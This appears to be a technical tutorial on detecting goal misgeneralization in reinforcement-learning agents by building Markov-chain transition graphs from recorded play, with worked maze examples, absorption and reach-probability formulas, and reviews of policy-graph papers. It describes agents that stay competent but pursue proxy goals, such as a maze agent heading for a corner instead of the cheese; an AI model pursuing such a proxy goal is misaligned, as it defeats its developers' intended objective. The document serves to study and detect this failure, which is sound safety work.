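# Detecting goal misgeneralization before deployment from an agent's behavioral state graph

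## Goal misgeneralization and the Markov chain of a trained agent

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of reinforcement learning in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in computer-generated mazes to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still navigated mazes it had never seen, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

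A developer would want to detect goal misgeneralization before deploying an agent. One way to try is to record the agent's moves from one state to the next and treat them as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The developer can then calculate which states the process ends up in and check whether the training goal explains them.

### Wrong goals and lost skills

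In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The intended goal is what the developers meant the reward to make the agent do, which here is to reach the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned the same reward in training but calls for different behavior elsewhere, which here is to reach the corner. Langosco and colleagues call these the intended objective and the behavioral objective. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

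An agent can also do badly because it no longer acts competently toward any goal, which is a capability failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a three-dimensional world where the agent must visit colored spheres in the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

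Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization a little more strictly. They require that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. If a mouse had to be retrained from scratch to find cheese outside the corner, Langosco and colleagues would say it had misgeneralized, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Both definitions depend on behavior and don't require the network to contain a representation of the goal, so they suit a method that records only behavior.

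The reward function in these cases is correct. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where developers give the system a goal that poorly represents what they want. A developer facing goal misgeneralization can therefore use the reward function to score the agent on any new level. The difficulty is choosing which levels to test and interpreting a low score.

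Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills; otherwise it tends to memorize action sequences that fail as soon as the environment changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not in the new environment. Both conditions are easy to meet in any complicated task, but they don't guarantee goal misgeneralization. Whether it happens depends mostly on what is easy for the network and training algorithm to learn. A proxy is often easier to learn than the real goal because it rests on simpler features or yields reward more often.

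### States, policies and levels

The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) illustrate the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. A state is a full description of where the walls, the objects and the agent are. The actions are up, down, left and right, and moving into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. An episode is one run, which ends when the agent reaches the goal object or after 200 steps. The policy is the trained rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

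Each training episode takes place in a new 8×8 maze, called a level. The mazes are procedurally generated, meaning that a program creates them.

Most of the documented cases of goal misgeneralization relevant to this method come from altered versions of Procgen, a suite of 16 game-like environments. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) introduced the suite to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The generator varies the layout, the artwork, and the positions of objects and enemies. The agent receives a 64×64-pixel color image and chooses among 15 actions.

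### From a policy to a Markov chain

In state $s$ the policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, and the environment then moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. Once both are fixed, the action can be summed away:

$$P(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$$

In *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020) call the result the Markov chain induced by the policy. According to the textbook chapter *Markov Chains*, the probability of the next move in such a chain may not depend on the states before the current one.

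A trained game agent's play forms a Markov chain if its weights no longer change and it acts only on the present state. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues are feedforward networks, which carry nothing over from one image to the next, so the chain's state only needs to include the full state of the game. For an agent with memory, it would also have to include the memory's contents. Cobbe and colleagues note that Procgen's transitions are deterministic. The transition probability $T$ is therefore always 0 or 1, and $P(s'\mid s)$ is the total probability of the actions that lead from $s$ to $s'$, so any branching within a level comes from the policy.

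Each episode stays within one maze, so each level has its own Markov chain. A developer who runs a thousand levels has a thousand chains, and estimating them from recorded play and combining them is a separate problem.

A transition graph represents the chain with a node for each state and an edge for each possible move, weighted by the move's probability.

- A transient state is one to which the agent may never return.
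- A recurrent state is one to which the agent is certain to return. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves and within which it keeps returning to each.
- An absorbing state is a recurrent class with one member: once in it, the agent stays.
- An attractor is a state or loop in which the agent's paths end, and its basin is the set of starting states from which the agent ends there.

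If the policy is also deterministic, every path must end in an attractor. Dash (2026) gives the proof for agents on small grids in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*. There are finitely many states, so a long enough path must return to one it has already visited. From there the agent repeats the same steps forever, so each state belongs to exactly one basin.

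When the policy is random, a state can belong to more than one basin. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives a very small example, in which two actions lead from the starting state to two different states that the agent never leaves. If the policy can take either action, the starting state belongs to both basins. We can still compute the absorption probability, which is the chance of ending in a given absorbing state or recurrent class from a given start. In this example, it equals the probability of the action that leads to that absorbing state.

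For larger chains there is a formula, which LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* derives. List the transient states first and the absorbing states after them. The table of transition probabilities then falls into four blocks:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}Q & R\\ 0 & I\end{pmatrix}$$

$Q$ holds the moves among transient states and $R$ the moves from transient to absorbing states. The zero block and the identity matrix $I$ express that an absorbing state has no way out. The powers of $Q$ give the chance of being in each transient state after one step, two steps and so on, and their sum

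$$N=I+Q+Q^2+\cdots=(I-Q)^{-1}$$

gives the expected number of visits to each transient state before absorption. To end in a particular absorbing state, the agent must at some moment be in a transient state and step from there into the absorbing one. Adding up all the ways this can happen gives the matrix of absorption probabilities:

$$B=(I-Q)^{-1}R$$

The same formula applies to a recurrent class of several states, such as a loop, once the class is merged into a single absorbing state.

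### A chain worked by hand

This invented example uses a T-shaped maze of five squares. The start S lies below a junction J. A dead end D is to the left of J, and a passage K to the right leads to the upper right corner C. During training, the cheese was in C. In the test level, it is in D, and the episode ends if the agent reaches D.

The policy does not depend on the cheese. At S the agent moves up with probability 0.8 and otherwise bumps into a wall. At J it goes right with probability 0.75, left with 0.15 and back down with 0.10. At K it goes right with probability 0.8 and left with 0.2. At C it pushes up or right against the walls, so it stays put.

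| From | to S | to J | to K | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |
| K | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows contain $Q$ (columns S, J and K) and $R$ (columns C and D). Write $b_S$, $b_J$ and $b_K$ for the chance of ending in the corner from each transient square. Each is the average of the chances at the next square, weighted by the probability of going there:

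$$b_S=0.2\,b_S+0.8\,b_J,\qquad b_J=0.1\,b_S+0.75\,b_K,\qquad b_K=0.2\,b_J+0.8$$

The first equation gives $b_S=b_J$. Putting this and the third equation into the second gives $b_J=0.25\,b_J+0.6$, so $b_J=0.8$, and then $b_K=0.96$. The matrix formula agrees:

$$N\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.42&1.33&1.00\\0.17&1.33&1.00\\0.03&0.27&1.20\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=NR=\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.20\\0.80&0.20\\0.96&0.04\end{pmatrix}$$

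The columns of $B$ correspond to the corner and the cheese. From the start state, the agent ends in the corner with probability 0.8 and at the cheese with probability 0.2. The top row of $N$ sums to 3.75, which is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach one of them.

The 0.2 arises because the agent sometimes strays into the dead end, where the rules stop the episode, and not because it has a weak preference for cheese. Langosco and colleagues accounted for the same kind of chance in a coin game by working out how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible.

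If the cheese is back in C and the agent steps back out of D whenever it strays there, the corner is the only absorbing state. The agent then ends in the corner with probability 1 from every square, so the same policy looks flawless.

Trained policies often leave a small probability on every action, which complicates almost every real case. Suppose the agent steps back from C to K with probability 0.01 at each step. The corner is now transient, the cheese is the only absorbing state, and the formula gives a probability of 1 that the agent ends at the cheese. This result is correct but useless in practice, because the agent takes about 2,000 steps on average to get there. With a limit of 200 steps, as in Brown and Young's mazes, about three in four episodes would end before the agent reached the cheese, nearly all of them with the agent in the corner.

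Dash makes the same distinction for deterministic policies, between the states from which the agent eventually reaches the goal and those from which it reaches it before time runs out. For a chain with randomness, the way to account for the time limit is to raise $P$ to the 200th power, which gives the probability of each state after 200 steps, and to use "attractor" loosely for any region the agent rarely leaves within an episode.

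### Comparing the ending with the goal

The proposed test compares where the chain ends with where it should end under the intended goal. For a given level and start, the tester marks the states that satisfy the intended goal and computes the probability that the agent ends in them, and in every other attractor, within the time limit. The tester then compares the agent's probability of reaching the goal with the highest that any policy could achieve on that level. In the T-shaped maze, the best policy reaches the cheese with probability 1, while the agent reaches it with probability 0.2 and ends in one corner with probability 0.8.

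The reward alone would have revealed the shortfall, but the graph also shows where the agent ends up, which is the first clue to what it is doing instead. The comparison works best when the goal is to reach a place. When the goal is to gather things along the way, the final position is not very informative, and the states need to include a count of what the agent has collected.

Three signatures are worth testing for:

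1. **An unexpected absorbing state.** The agent comes to rest somewhere that neither satisfies the intended goal nor ends the episode under the rules. Dash calls this a spurious fixed point. The tester has to set aside endings that the game imposes, such as the agent's death.
2. **A loop.** The agent circles through several states without reaching the goal. In the strict case these form a recurrent class; in the loose case the agent rarely breaks out before time runs out.
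3. **An attractor that persists when the target is moved.** The tester runs two levels that are alike except for the position of the target, and the agent's paths end in the same place in both.

An unexpected absorbing state or loop is visible in a single graph, but a capability failure can also produce one. For example, the agent with the upside-down view, stuck near the top of its map, would show up as an absorbing state or a tight loop. A persistent attractor is better evidence because it comes from an experiment in which the tester changed the intended goal and the agent still ended up in the same state. The tester also has to vary the starting position, since an agent that memorized a route from a fixed start would produce the same result. Even then, an agent that gets stuck against the same wall every time could be mistaken for one pursuing a goal, and ruling that out takes a separate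 test of goal-directedness.

### What "before deployment" allows

The developer of a simulated agent can run it any number of times on any level the generator can produce, and can place the cheese or the starting position anywhere, but does not know which shift deployment will bring. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) similarly assumes no prior knowledge of the proxy goal or of the levels that would expose it, but does assume that developers can train on such levels once someone has identified them.

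They also define "expose" precisely. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. The risky case is a shift from training levels that are nearly all non-distinguishing to deployment levels that are nearly all distinguishing. Training scores give little warning of this risk. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly on every level loses at most 0.001 from its average score.

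Graphs of the ordinary training levels would give no more warning, as the T-shaped maze showed when the cheese was back in its corner. The method requires at least one distinguishing level, which the developer has to find without knowing what the proxy is. If every level the developer can test before deployment is non-distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly also does as well as possible on the intended goal in all of them, so the comparison reveals no problem.

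## Building a transition graph from recorded play

On a small enough level, a developer can compute the agent's Markov chain exactly from the policy and the simulator, as Dash did for deterministic policies on grids. A Procgen level has far too many states for this, so the developer has to estimate a smaller chain from recorded episodes.

Building and analyzing the graph takes six steps: logging episodes from varied starts, grouping the game's detailed states into fewer states, counting the moves between them, attaching confidence intervals, finding the sets of states that the agent never leaves, and computing the probability of ending in each. An error at any step can make the agent appear to have a wrong goal or hide one that it has.

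### Logging the episodes

For every step, the log should contain the level, the full game state, the action and the next state. It should also record why each episode ended, because successes, deaths and expired time limits need different treatment later. The agent has to run exactly as it will after deployment, because an agent that samples its actions produces a different chain from one that always takes the most likely action, even with the same network.

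The starting positions have to vary because an agent that always begins in the same place may never enter half of the maze. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) lists incomplete coverage as a limitation of graphs built from observation, since they cannot support conclusions about unrecorded moves. The paper suggests that someone with access to the environment could build a policy that seeks out the unobserved parts.

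Adding random actions is another way to reach more states. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, had a trained Procgen agent act at random with probability 0.2 while they collected states. This is a problem for a transition graph because a fifth of the recorded moves no longer come from the policy. The tester can keep the states that the random moves led to but leave the moves themselves out of the count. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, filter old training data in a similar way, discarding every recorded move whose action differs from the one the current policy would choose.

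### Choosing the states

A state abstraction puts many detailed states into one group and treats the group as a single state. If $x$ and $y$ are two groups, the chance of moving from $x$ to $y$ becomes an average over the detailed states in $x$:

$$\hat P(y\mid x)=\sum_{s\in x} w(s\mid x)\sum_{s'\in y}P(s'\mid s)$$

Here $w(s\mid x)$ is the share of recorded visits to $x$ that were visits to $s$. The average is exact if every detailed state in $x$ has the same chance of leading to $y$. Otherwise the average depends on $w$, which depends on where the tester started the agent. Two testers with the same agent and levels can therefore get different graphs.

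To combine levels, the tester needs states that mean the same thing in every level, such as "at the target", "at the far wall", "in a corridor" and "dead". Coordinates don't work because the same square can be a corridor in one maze and a wall in another. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use labels of this kind for Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook soup together. Their labels describe what the agent is holding, how full each pot is, and which action would bring the agent closer to each item. Labels may also need to include what the agent has collected, as in a game where it gathers keys to open chests.

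The graph can show only the distinctions in its vocabulary of labels. The target and the suspected proxy need separate labels, and places that are both need a third. In the mazes that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the cheese is in the corner, so every arrival gets the joint label. In their test mazes, the cheese and the corner are in different places, so arrivals at each get different labels. Without a label for the corner, the agent's paths would end in "elsewhere", and the graph would show that the agent failed but not where it went.

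Pooling levels under a shared vocabulary can also produce wrong predictions when the agent behaves differently across levels. Suppose that in half of the levels the agent leaves a corner with probability 0.1 per step and then goes to the target, and in the other half it never leaves. The tester records 100 steps in each level, starting from the corner. Each level in the first half contributes about 10 corner steps and one exit, and each level in the second half contributes 100 corner steps and no exit, so the pooled chance of leaving is about 1 in 110 per step. A chain with this probability gives the agent a 99% chance of leaving the corner within 500 steps, but the true chance across all levels is 50%.

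The pooled chain fails because the agent's history helps predict its next state, even when its current state is known. For example, an agent that has been in the corner for 60 steps is almost certainly in a level where it can't leave. The tester should therefore keep a separate graph for each level, pool only levels of the same type, and report how much the results vary between levels.

### Letting an algorithm group the states

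Choosing labels by hand takes knowledge of the game, and several researchers have automated the job to explain what agents do. Topin and Veloso build an Abstracted Policy Graph, a Markov chain whose nodes are groups of states that the agent treats alike. Their algorithm begins with one group for each action. It then repeatedly splits a group on the feature that matters most to the value function, the agent's estimate of its future reward, until no feature matters more than a set threshold. In an artificial manufacturing task, the number of nodes grew slowly while the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion. The graph predicted the agent's later actions correctly when the task had no randomness, but with randomness its accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps ahead.

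Grouping states by the value function is risky when testing for goal misgeneralization. If an agent was trained with cheese in the corner, its value function probably predicts a high reward there whether or not the cheese is present. The algorithm would then treat the cheese's position as irrelevant and merge "in the corner with the cheese" and "in the corner without it". The test depends on keeping these states separate, even though the agent may treat them alike.

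*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents CAPS, a method that clusters fewer than 500 recorded time steps and labels each cluster with simple, user-supplied descriptions. Smaller graphs are easier to read and larger ones match the agent more closely, so CAPS balances the two. People who saw the graphs identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. Five hundred steps may be enough to illustrate a policy, but they are far too few to establish that an agent stays in a corner, because a single episode in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes could take up a large share of them.

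Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to compress sequences of states and actions into a limited set of codes, which become the graph's nodes. They argue that transition counts alone can split one behavior into several clusters because of minor variations, or merge two behaviors because the agent often switches between them. So they add a term for the distance between codes to each edge weight and then cluster the graph. This helps identify behaviors such as "crossing lava", but the edge weights are no longer probabilities. The clustering also adds together the weights in the two directions, which removes the difference between entering a region and leaving it. A tester could use the clusters as states but would have to count the moves from the raw log.

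Zhang and colleagues worked directly with Procgen's images by adding a module to the agent's network that sorts each image into one of eight clusters. They trained the module together with the policy. Trained agents moved between clusters less often than untrained ones in Jumper (a probability of 0.22 per step versus 0.58) and in FruitBot (0.11 versus 0.28), but hardly less often in Ninja. Fifteen human evaluators mostly agreed that each cluster showed one consistent skill.

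Two of their examples show the danger of treating such clusters as states. In Ninja, the agent crosses the level to touch a mushroom at the right end, and the researchers described one cluster as moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom. In one episode, with the right-hand wall in view but no mushroom, the agent paced back and forth on the ledge for a long time, and its images stayed in that cluster throughout. In Jumper, where a radar points to a carrot, the researchers erased the carrot from an image, and the module still put the image in the same cluster.

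A graph of the Ninja clusters would show the agent arriving at "touching the mushroom" and staying there. The clusters follow the features the network uses, which in a misgeneralizing agent are those of the proxy. To expose the mismatch, the tester has to get the mushroom's position from the simulator and record it separately.

### Counting moves and estimating the error

Once every step has a label, the estimated probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is $c_{ij}/c_i$, where $c_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from $i$ to $j$ and $c_i$ is the total number of moves out of $i$. A step that stays in the same state counts as a move from that state to itself.

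Testers commonly compute confidence intervals in one of two ways. The Bayesian method draws many possible versions of each row of the transition table from a Dirichlet distribution based on the row's counts, and recomputes the final result for each draw. The bootstrap resamples whole episodes with replacement and rebuilds the graph each time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits absorbing Markov chains to the logs of language-model agents, uses both and finds that the intervals typically agree to within about 0.01. If the levels differ much, the tester should resample levels first and then the episodes within them, since even a thousand episodes on one level contain little information about another.

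A log of recorded play can miss rare exits from a state. Suppose the agent spends 400 logged steps in a corner and never leaves. The estimated chance of leaving is 0, but if the true chance were 0.0075 per step, a log of that length would still contain no exit one time in twenty, and the agent would leave the corner within 500 steps about 98% of the time. To be 95% confident that the agent leaves in fewer than one 500-step episode in twenty, the tester needs about 29,000 steps in the corner without an exit, or nearly 60 full episodes.

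Statisticians often add a small number to every count so that a move nobody observed does not get a probability of zero. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one:

$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}$$

where $m$ is the number of transient states and the 2 stands for the final states, success and failure. This is reasonable for estimating how reliable a system is, but it erases the evidence that the present test needs. With four transient states and 400 recorded steps in the corner, the formula gives the agent a chance of 1 in 406 per step of going straight from the corner to success. No state can then be a trap, whatever the agent does. A tester who wants to smooth the counts should add much less than one, and only to moves that the rules of the game allow.

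Four 2026 papers build transition graphs from the logs of tool-using language-model agents. *Your Agent Has a Genome* sorts the steps of 347 runs by type and finds that execution is followed by more execution 68.0% of the time, exploration by more exploration 57.2% of the time, and execution by a check of the work only 2.1% of the time. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* pools agents' actions from ten worlds, leaves out states with fewer than 20 visits, and re-estimates the transition probabilities for each world to measure how much they vary. *Automata from Agent Traces* reconstructs simple state machines from logs and uses them to flag coding runs that are likely to fail. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits Markov chains to half of the runs from seven controlled test systems and predicts the success rate in the other half to within 0.053 at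 every step limit. The states in all four papers are types of step rather than situations in the world, so an attractor would be a habit, such as endless exploring, and would not identify the outcome the agent was heading for.

### When the present state is not enough

Even if the full game is a Markov chain, the grouped version may not be. An agent at a junction may turn left if it came from the corner and right if it came from the start. If the junction has a single label, the graph would mix these two behaviors, and its long-run predictions could be badly wrong.

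The simplest check is to see whether the previous label helps to predict the next one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares a first-order chain, which uses only the present state, with a second-order chain, which also uses the one before:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}}=-2(\ell_2-\ell_1)+2(k_2-k_1)$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ measure how well the first-order and second-order chains fit the log, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of probabilities that must be estimated for each. A positive result favors the first-order chain. With ten labels, $k_1$ is 90 and $k_2$ is 900, so the result for a short log will usually favor the first-order chain whether or not that chain is correct.

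Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a test for non-Markovian numerical observations. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A simple regression then predicts the remaining errors, with and without the two preceding steps. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the error that including those steps removes. Mysore also describes an earlier test by Shi and colleagues that gives only a yes-or-no answer.

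When Mysore hid the velocities in CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the score for a trained agent rose from 0.00 to 0.42. An ordinary agent trained without velocities earned a reward of 43, while one that also received the two previous observations earned the maximum of 500. The results were much less convincing when Mysore tested 16 combinations of environment and training algorithm with noise that carried over from one step to the next. As this carry-over grew stronger, the score rose in 7 combinations and fell in 8, because the random forest had learned the pattern of the noise, leaving no pattern for the regression to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the Markov assumption holds. The method also doesn't yet work on images, so it can't be applied directly to a Procgen agent's observations.

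A more practical check is to fit the chain to half of the episodes and compare its predictions with the other half. If the chain predicts that the agent reaches the target in 26% of episodes, but the agent actually reaches it in 45%, the tester needs finer labels. For example, the tester could split "at the junction" according to where the agent came from.

The tester could also count how many episodes end at the target. For the starting positions in the log, that count is a better estimate than the chain's because it doesn't depend on the Markov assumption. The chain adds the probability of ending at the target from every other state, the places where the agent's paths divide, and estimates for episodes longer than those recorded, which are the least trustworthy of the three.

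### Endings and time limits

Many games end the episode when the agent reaches the target. This makes the target an absorbing state, so the agent "staying" there is no evidence that it was seeking the target. An agent that moves at random in a closed maze will also end up there, given enough time. The useful evidence is how often and how quickly the agent reaches the target, compared with an agent that is indifferent to it.

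Topin and Veloso send every move that ends an episode to a dummy state that leads only to itself. Using a separate dummy state for each way an episode can end under the rules, such as success or death, is better here because a single state would count falling into a pit and reaching the cheese as the same ending.

The time limit needs different treatment because it doesn't depend on what the agent does. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts the moves before the cutoff but records no ending. It notes that this can distort the estimates if many runs are cut off, though fewer than one in ten were in its data. In a test for goal misgeneralization, the agent may wait in a corner until time runs out in most episodes, so the tester has to treat these cutoffs as a main result.

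A subtler error occurs when the simulator starts a new episode automatically and the logging program records a move from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. If the agent is in the corner when a 500-step episode ends, the graph contains an edge from the corner back to the start, so the agent appears to leave the corner about once every 500 steps even if it never does.

Time limits also shorten recorded dwell times. If an agent typically stays in a corner for 2,000 steps, no recorded stay in a 500-step episode can exceed 500, and the average will be far too low. The tester can avoid this by dividing the total steps spent in the corner by the number of times the agent left it.

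### Finding the sets that the agent never leaves

A strongly connected component is a set of states in which the agent can reach every state from every other. Standard algorithms find all of these components quickly, even in large graphs. In a finite chain, a component with no edge leading out is a recurrent class, so the tester can merge it into one absorbing state and calculate $B$ as in the T-shaped maze.

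Sartea, Farinelli and Murari (2019), in *Agent Behavioral Analysis Based on Absorbing Markov Chains*, used almost the same procedure to recognize what an agent was doing. They built a chain from each agent's observed behavior and merged each component that had no way out into a single state. They then calculated the probability of ever getting from each state to each of the others, and trained a standard classifier on these probabilities to recognize known types of agents.

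They tested the method on three problems and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes:

- In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, the classifier had to identify six strategies from 120 chains. It scored 0.94 overall.
- In a repeated lottery, it had to identify nine strategies from 180 chains, some with as many as 1,913 states. It scored 0.96.
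- With about 1,200 samples of Android malware from 23 families, the long-run probabilities helped most when the malware hid among irrelevant actions. For the Kemoge family the score was 0.92, against 0.44 for a classifier that used the ordinary one-step probabilities. For some simpler families the one-step probabilities did slightly better, for example 0.93 against 0.90 for Kuguo.

The malware result is encouraging for detecting goal misgeneralization, because an agent that pursues a proxy also makes many moves that have little to do with where it ends up. But the classifier can only recognize types that were in its training data. To use it for this purpose, a developer would need example agents for each possible proxy, but the developer doesn't know what the proxy is.

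In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method confused a player that cooperated at random half the time with one that did so four times out of five, scoring 0.79 and 0.85 on the two strategies. Sartea and colleagues explain that all the states formed a single component, in which every state eventually leads to every other, so the long-run probabilities were nearly identical. They call this a pathological case that is unlikely in more complex models, but a very similar situation is normal for the agents that reinforcement learning usually produces.

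### Why softmax policies share the same recurrent classes

Most policy networks end in a softmax, which turns the network's score $z_a$ for each action into a probability:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so the agent has a nonzero chance of taking every action in every state. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, prove that all policies with this property have the same recurrent and transient states. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, state the result for each recurrent class, so all such policies also have the same recurrent classes.

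If the policy gives every action a nonzero probability, the graph has an edge from $s$ to $s'$ whenever some action can lead from $s$ to $s'$. The rules of the game therefore determine which edges exist, and the policy determines only their weights. In a finite chain, whether the agent can leave a set of states forever depends only on the edges.

In a maze where the agent can walk from any square to any other and the episode ends at the cheese, the cheese is the only recurrent class for every softmax policy, whether the policy seeks the cheese, seeks the corner or avoids the cheese as far as it can. Given unlimited time, all of these policies reach the cheese with probability 1. Identifying the recurrent classes, even exactly, therefore reveals nothing about the agent's goal. If the level has two possible endings, such as the cheese and a pit, the probability of reaching each can still differ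 between policies, but a corner that the agent can leave will never be one of the endings.

The corner may look absorbing in a short log because the log contains no exit from it. This is not a sound basis for a safety test, because the result depends on how much the tester recorded. If the agent leaves with probability 0.0005 per step, a log with 500 steps in the corner has a 22% chance of containing an exit, and one with 10,000 steps has a 99% chance.

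The tester could also make the policy deterministic by always choosing the most likely action, which gives true absorbing states and loops. But the deterministic agent may get stuck against a wall where the original, which samples its actions, would soon have moved away by chance. The result therefore only applies if the developer will deploy the deterministic version.

### Reach probabilities and dwell times

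The better solution is to ask what the agent does within the length of an episode. Let $F_h(s)$ be the probability that the agent reaches the target within $h$ steps from state $s$. At the target it is always 1. Elsewhere $F_0(s)=0$, and the rest follows one step at a time:

$$F_h(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,F_{h-1}(s')$$

This counts an agent that touches the target and moves on, which the final position alone would miss.

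An invented example shows how much the time limit matters. The start always leads to a junction. From there, the agent goes to the target with probability 0.2, to a corner with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.1. At each step in the corner, it returns to the junction with probability 0.0005 and otherwise stays. The episode ends at the target.

If the agent never left the corner, it would reach the target with probability $0.2/(0.2+0.7)\approx0.22$, since a return to the start only repeats the choice. Because it does occasionally leave the corner, the probability slowly increases:

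| Steps allowed | Has reached the target | Is in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | more than 0.99 | less than 0.01 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

The agent needs about 7,000 steps on average to reach the target, so with a 500-step limit it fails in roughly three out of four episodes.

A second invented agent on the same level moves from the junction to the target with probability 0.9, to the corner with probability 0.05 and to the start with probability 0.05. It leaves the corner with probability 0.5 per step. Its graph has the same edges, recurrent class and absorption probability as the first agent's, but this agent is practically certain to reach the target within 500 steps.

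Dwell time, the number of steps that the agent spends in a state, separates the two agents just as clearly. A visit to the corner lasts 2,000 steps on average for the first agent if nothing interrupts it, and two steps for the second. To find the expected number of steps in each transient state within an episode of $h$ steps, the tester cuts off the sum for the matrix $N$ after $h$ terms:

$$N_h=I+Q+Q^2+\cdots+Q^{h-1}$$

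In a 500-step episode the first agent spends about 377 steps in the corner, and the second spends about 0.1.

Both measures depend on the time limit, so the tester should use the limit that will apply in deployment and repeat the calculation with shorter and longer ones. If deployment has no fixed limit, results for several limits are more informative than any single number. In this example, the share of episodes that reach the target hardly changes between 10 and 500 steps, which indicates that the agent settles early and stays where it is.

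### Measuring progress toward a named goal

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues offer a way to test specific hypotheses about what an agent is trying to do. Their policy graph records how often the agent takes each action in each state and which states follow. A person then proposes a "desire", made up of a set of states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ to perform in them. For serving soup in Overcooked, $S_d$ contains the states where the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and $a_d$ is interacting with the counter.

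The intention value $I_d(s)$ is the probability that the agent will eventually fulfil the desire, starting from state $s$:

$$I_d(s)=P(\text{fulfils } d\mid s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\text{ without fulfilling } d\mid s)\,I_d(s')$$

This is an absorption probability, with the fulfilment of the desire as the absorbing state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compute it backward, starting from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire. The algorithm assigns each of these states the probability that the agent fulfils the desire immediately. It then passes each amount back to the preceding states, multiplied by the probability of the move between them, and stops when an amount falls below a cutoff $\epsilon$.

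The value has no time limit, so it is subject to the softmax problem. It also depends on the cutoff, which is easy to overlook. In the corner example, the exact value from the start is 1, but with a cutoff of 0.001 the algorithm never counts the rare exits from the corner and gives 0.22. This is close to the true value for a 500-step episode only because of the choice of cutoff. A tester would do better to replace the cutoff with the number of steps in an episode.

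A second setting, the commitment threshold $C$, is the minimum value at which one attributes the intention to the agent. Two metrics measure the effect of this choice. The first is the share of time the agent spends in states where the value is at least $C$, which indicates how much of its behavior the desire could explain. The second is the average value in those states, which indicates how often the explanation is right. Lowering $C$ explains more behavior but makes the explanation wrong more often.

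The test used 1,500 recorded episodes of up to 400 steps in two Overcooked kitchens, with $C$ set to 0.5. The desires were to start a pot, add onions to a pot already in use and serve soup. In the smaller kitchen, one agent in each pair mostly cooked and the other mostly served. In the other kitchen, one agent had learned to work with a partner that imitated human players, and the partner often blocked it. The agent spent 80% of its time waiting for onions, and no intention could be attributed to it during those periods.

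In one state in the smaller kitchen, an agent stood in front of finished soup holding a dish, yet the value for serving was only 0.505. Its partner was near the dishes and often fetched one too, and in about half of these cases the first agent left the serving to its partner.

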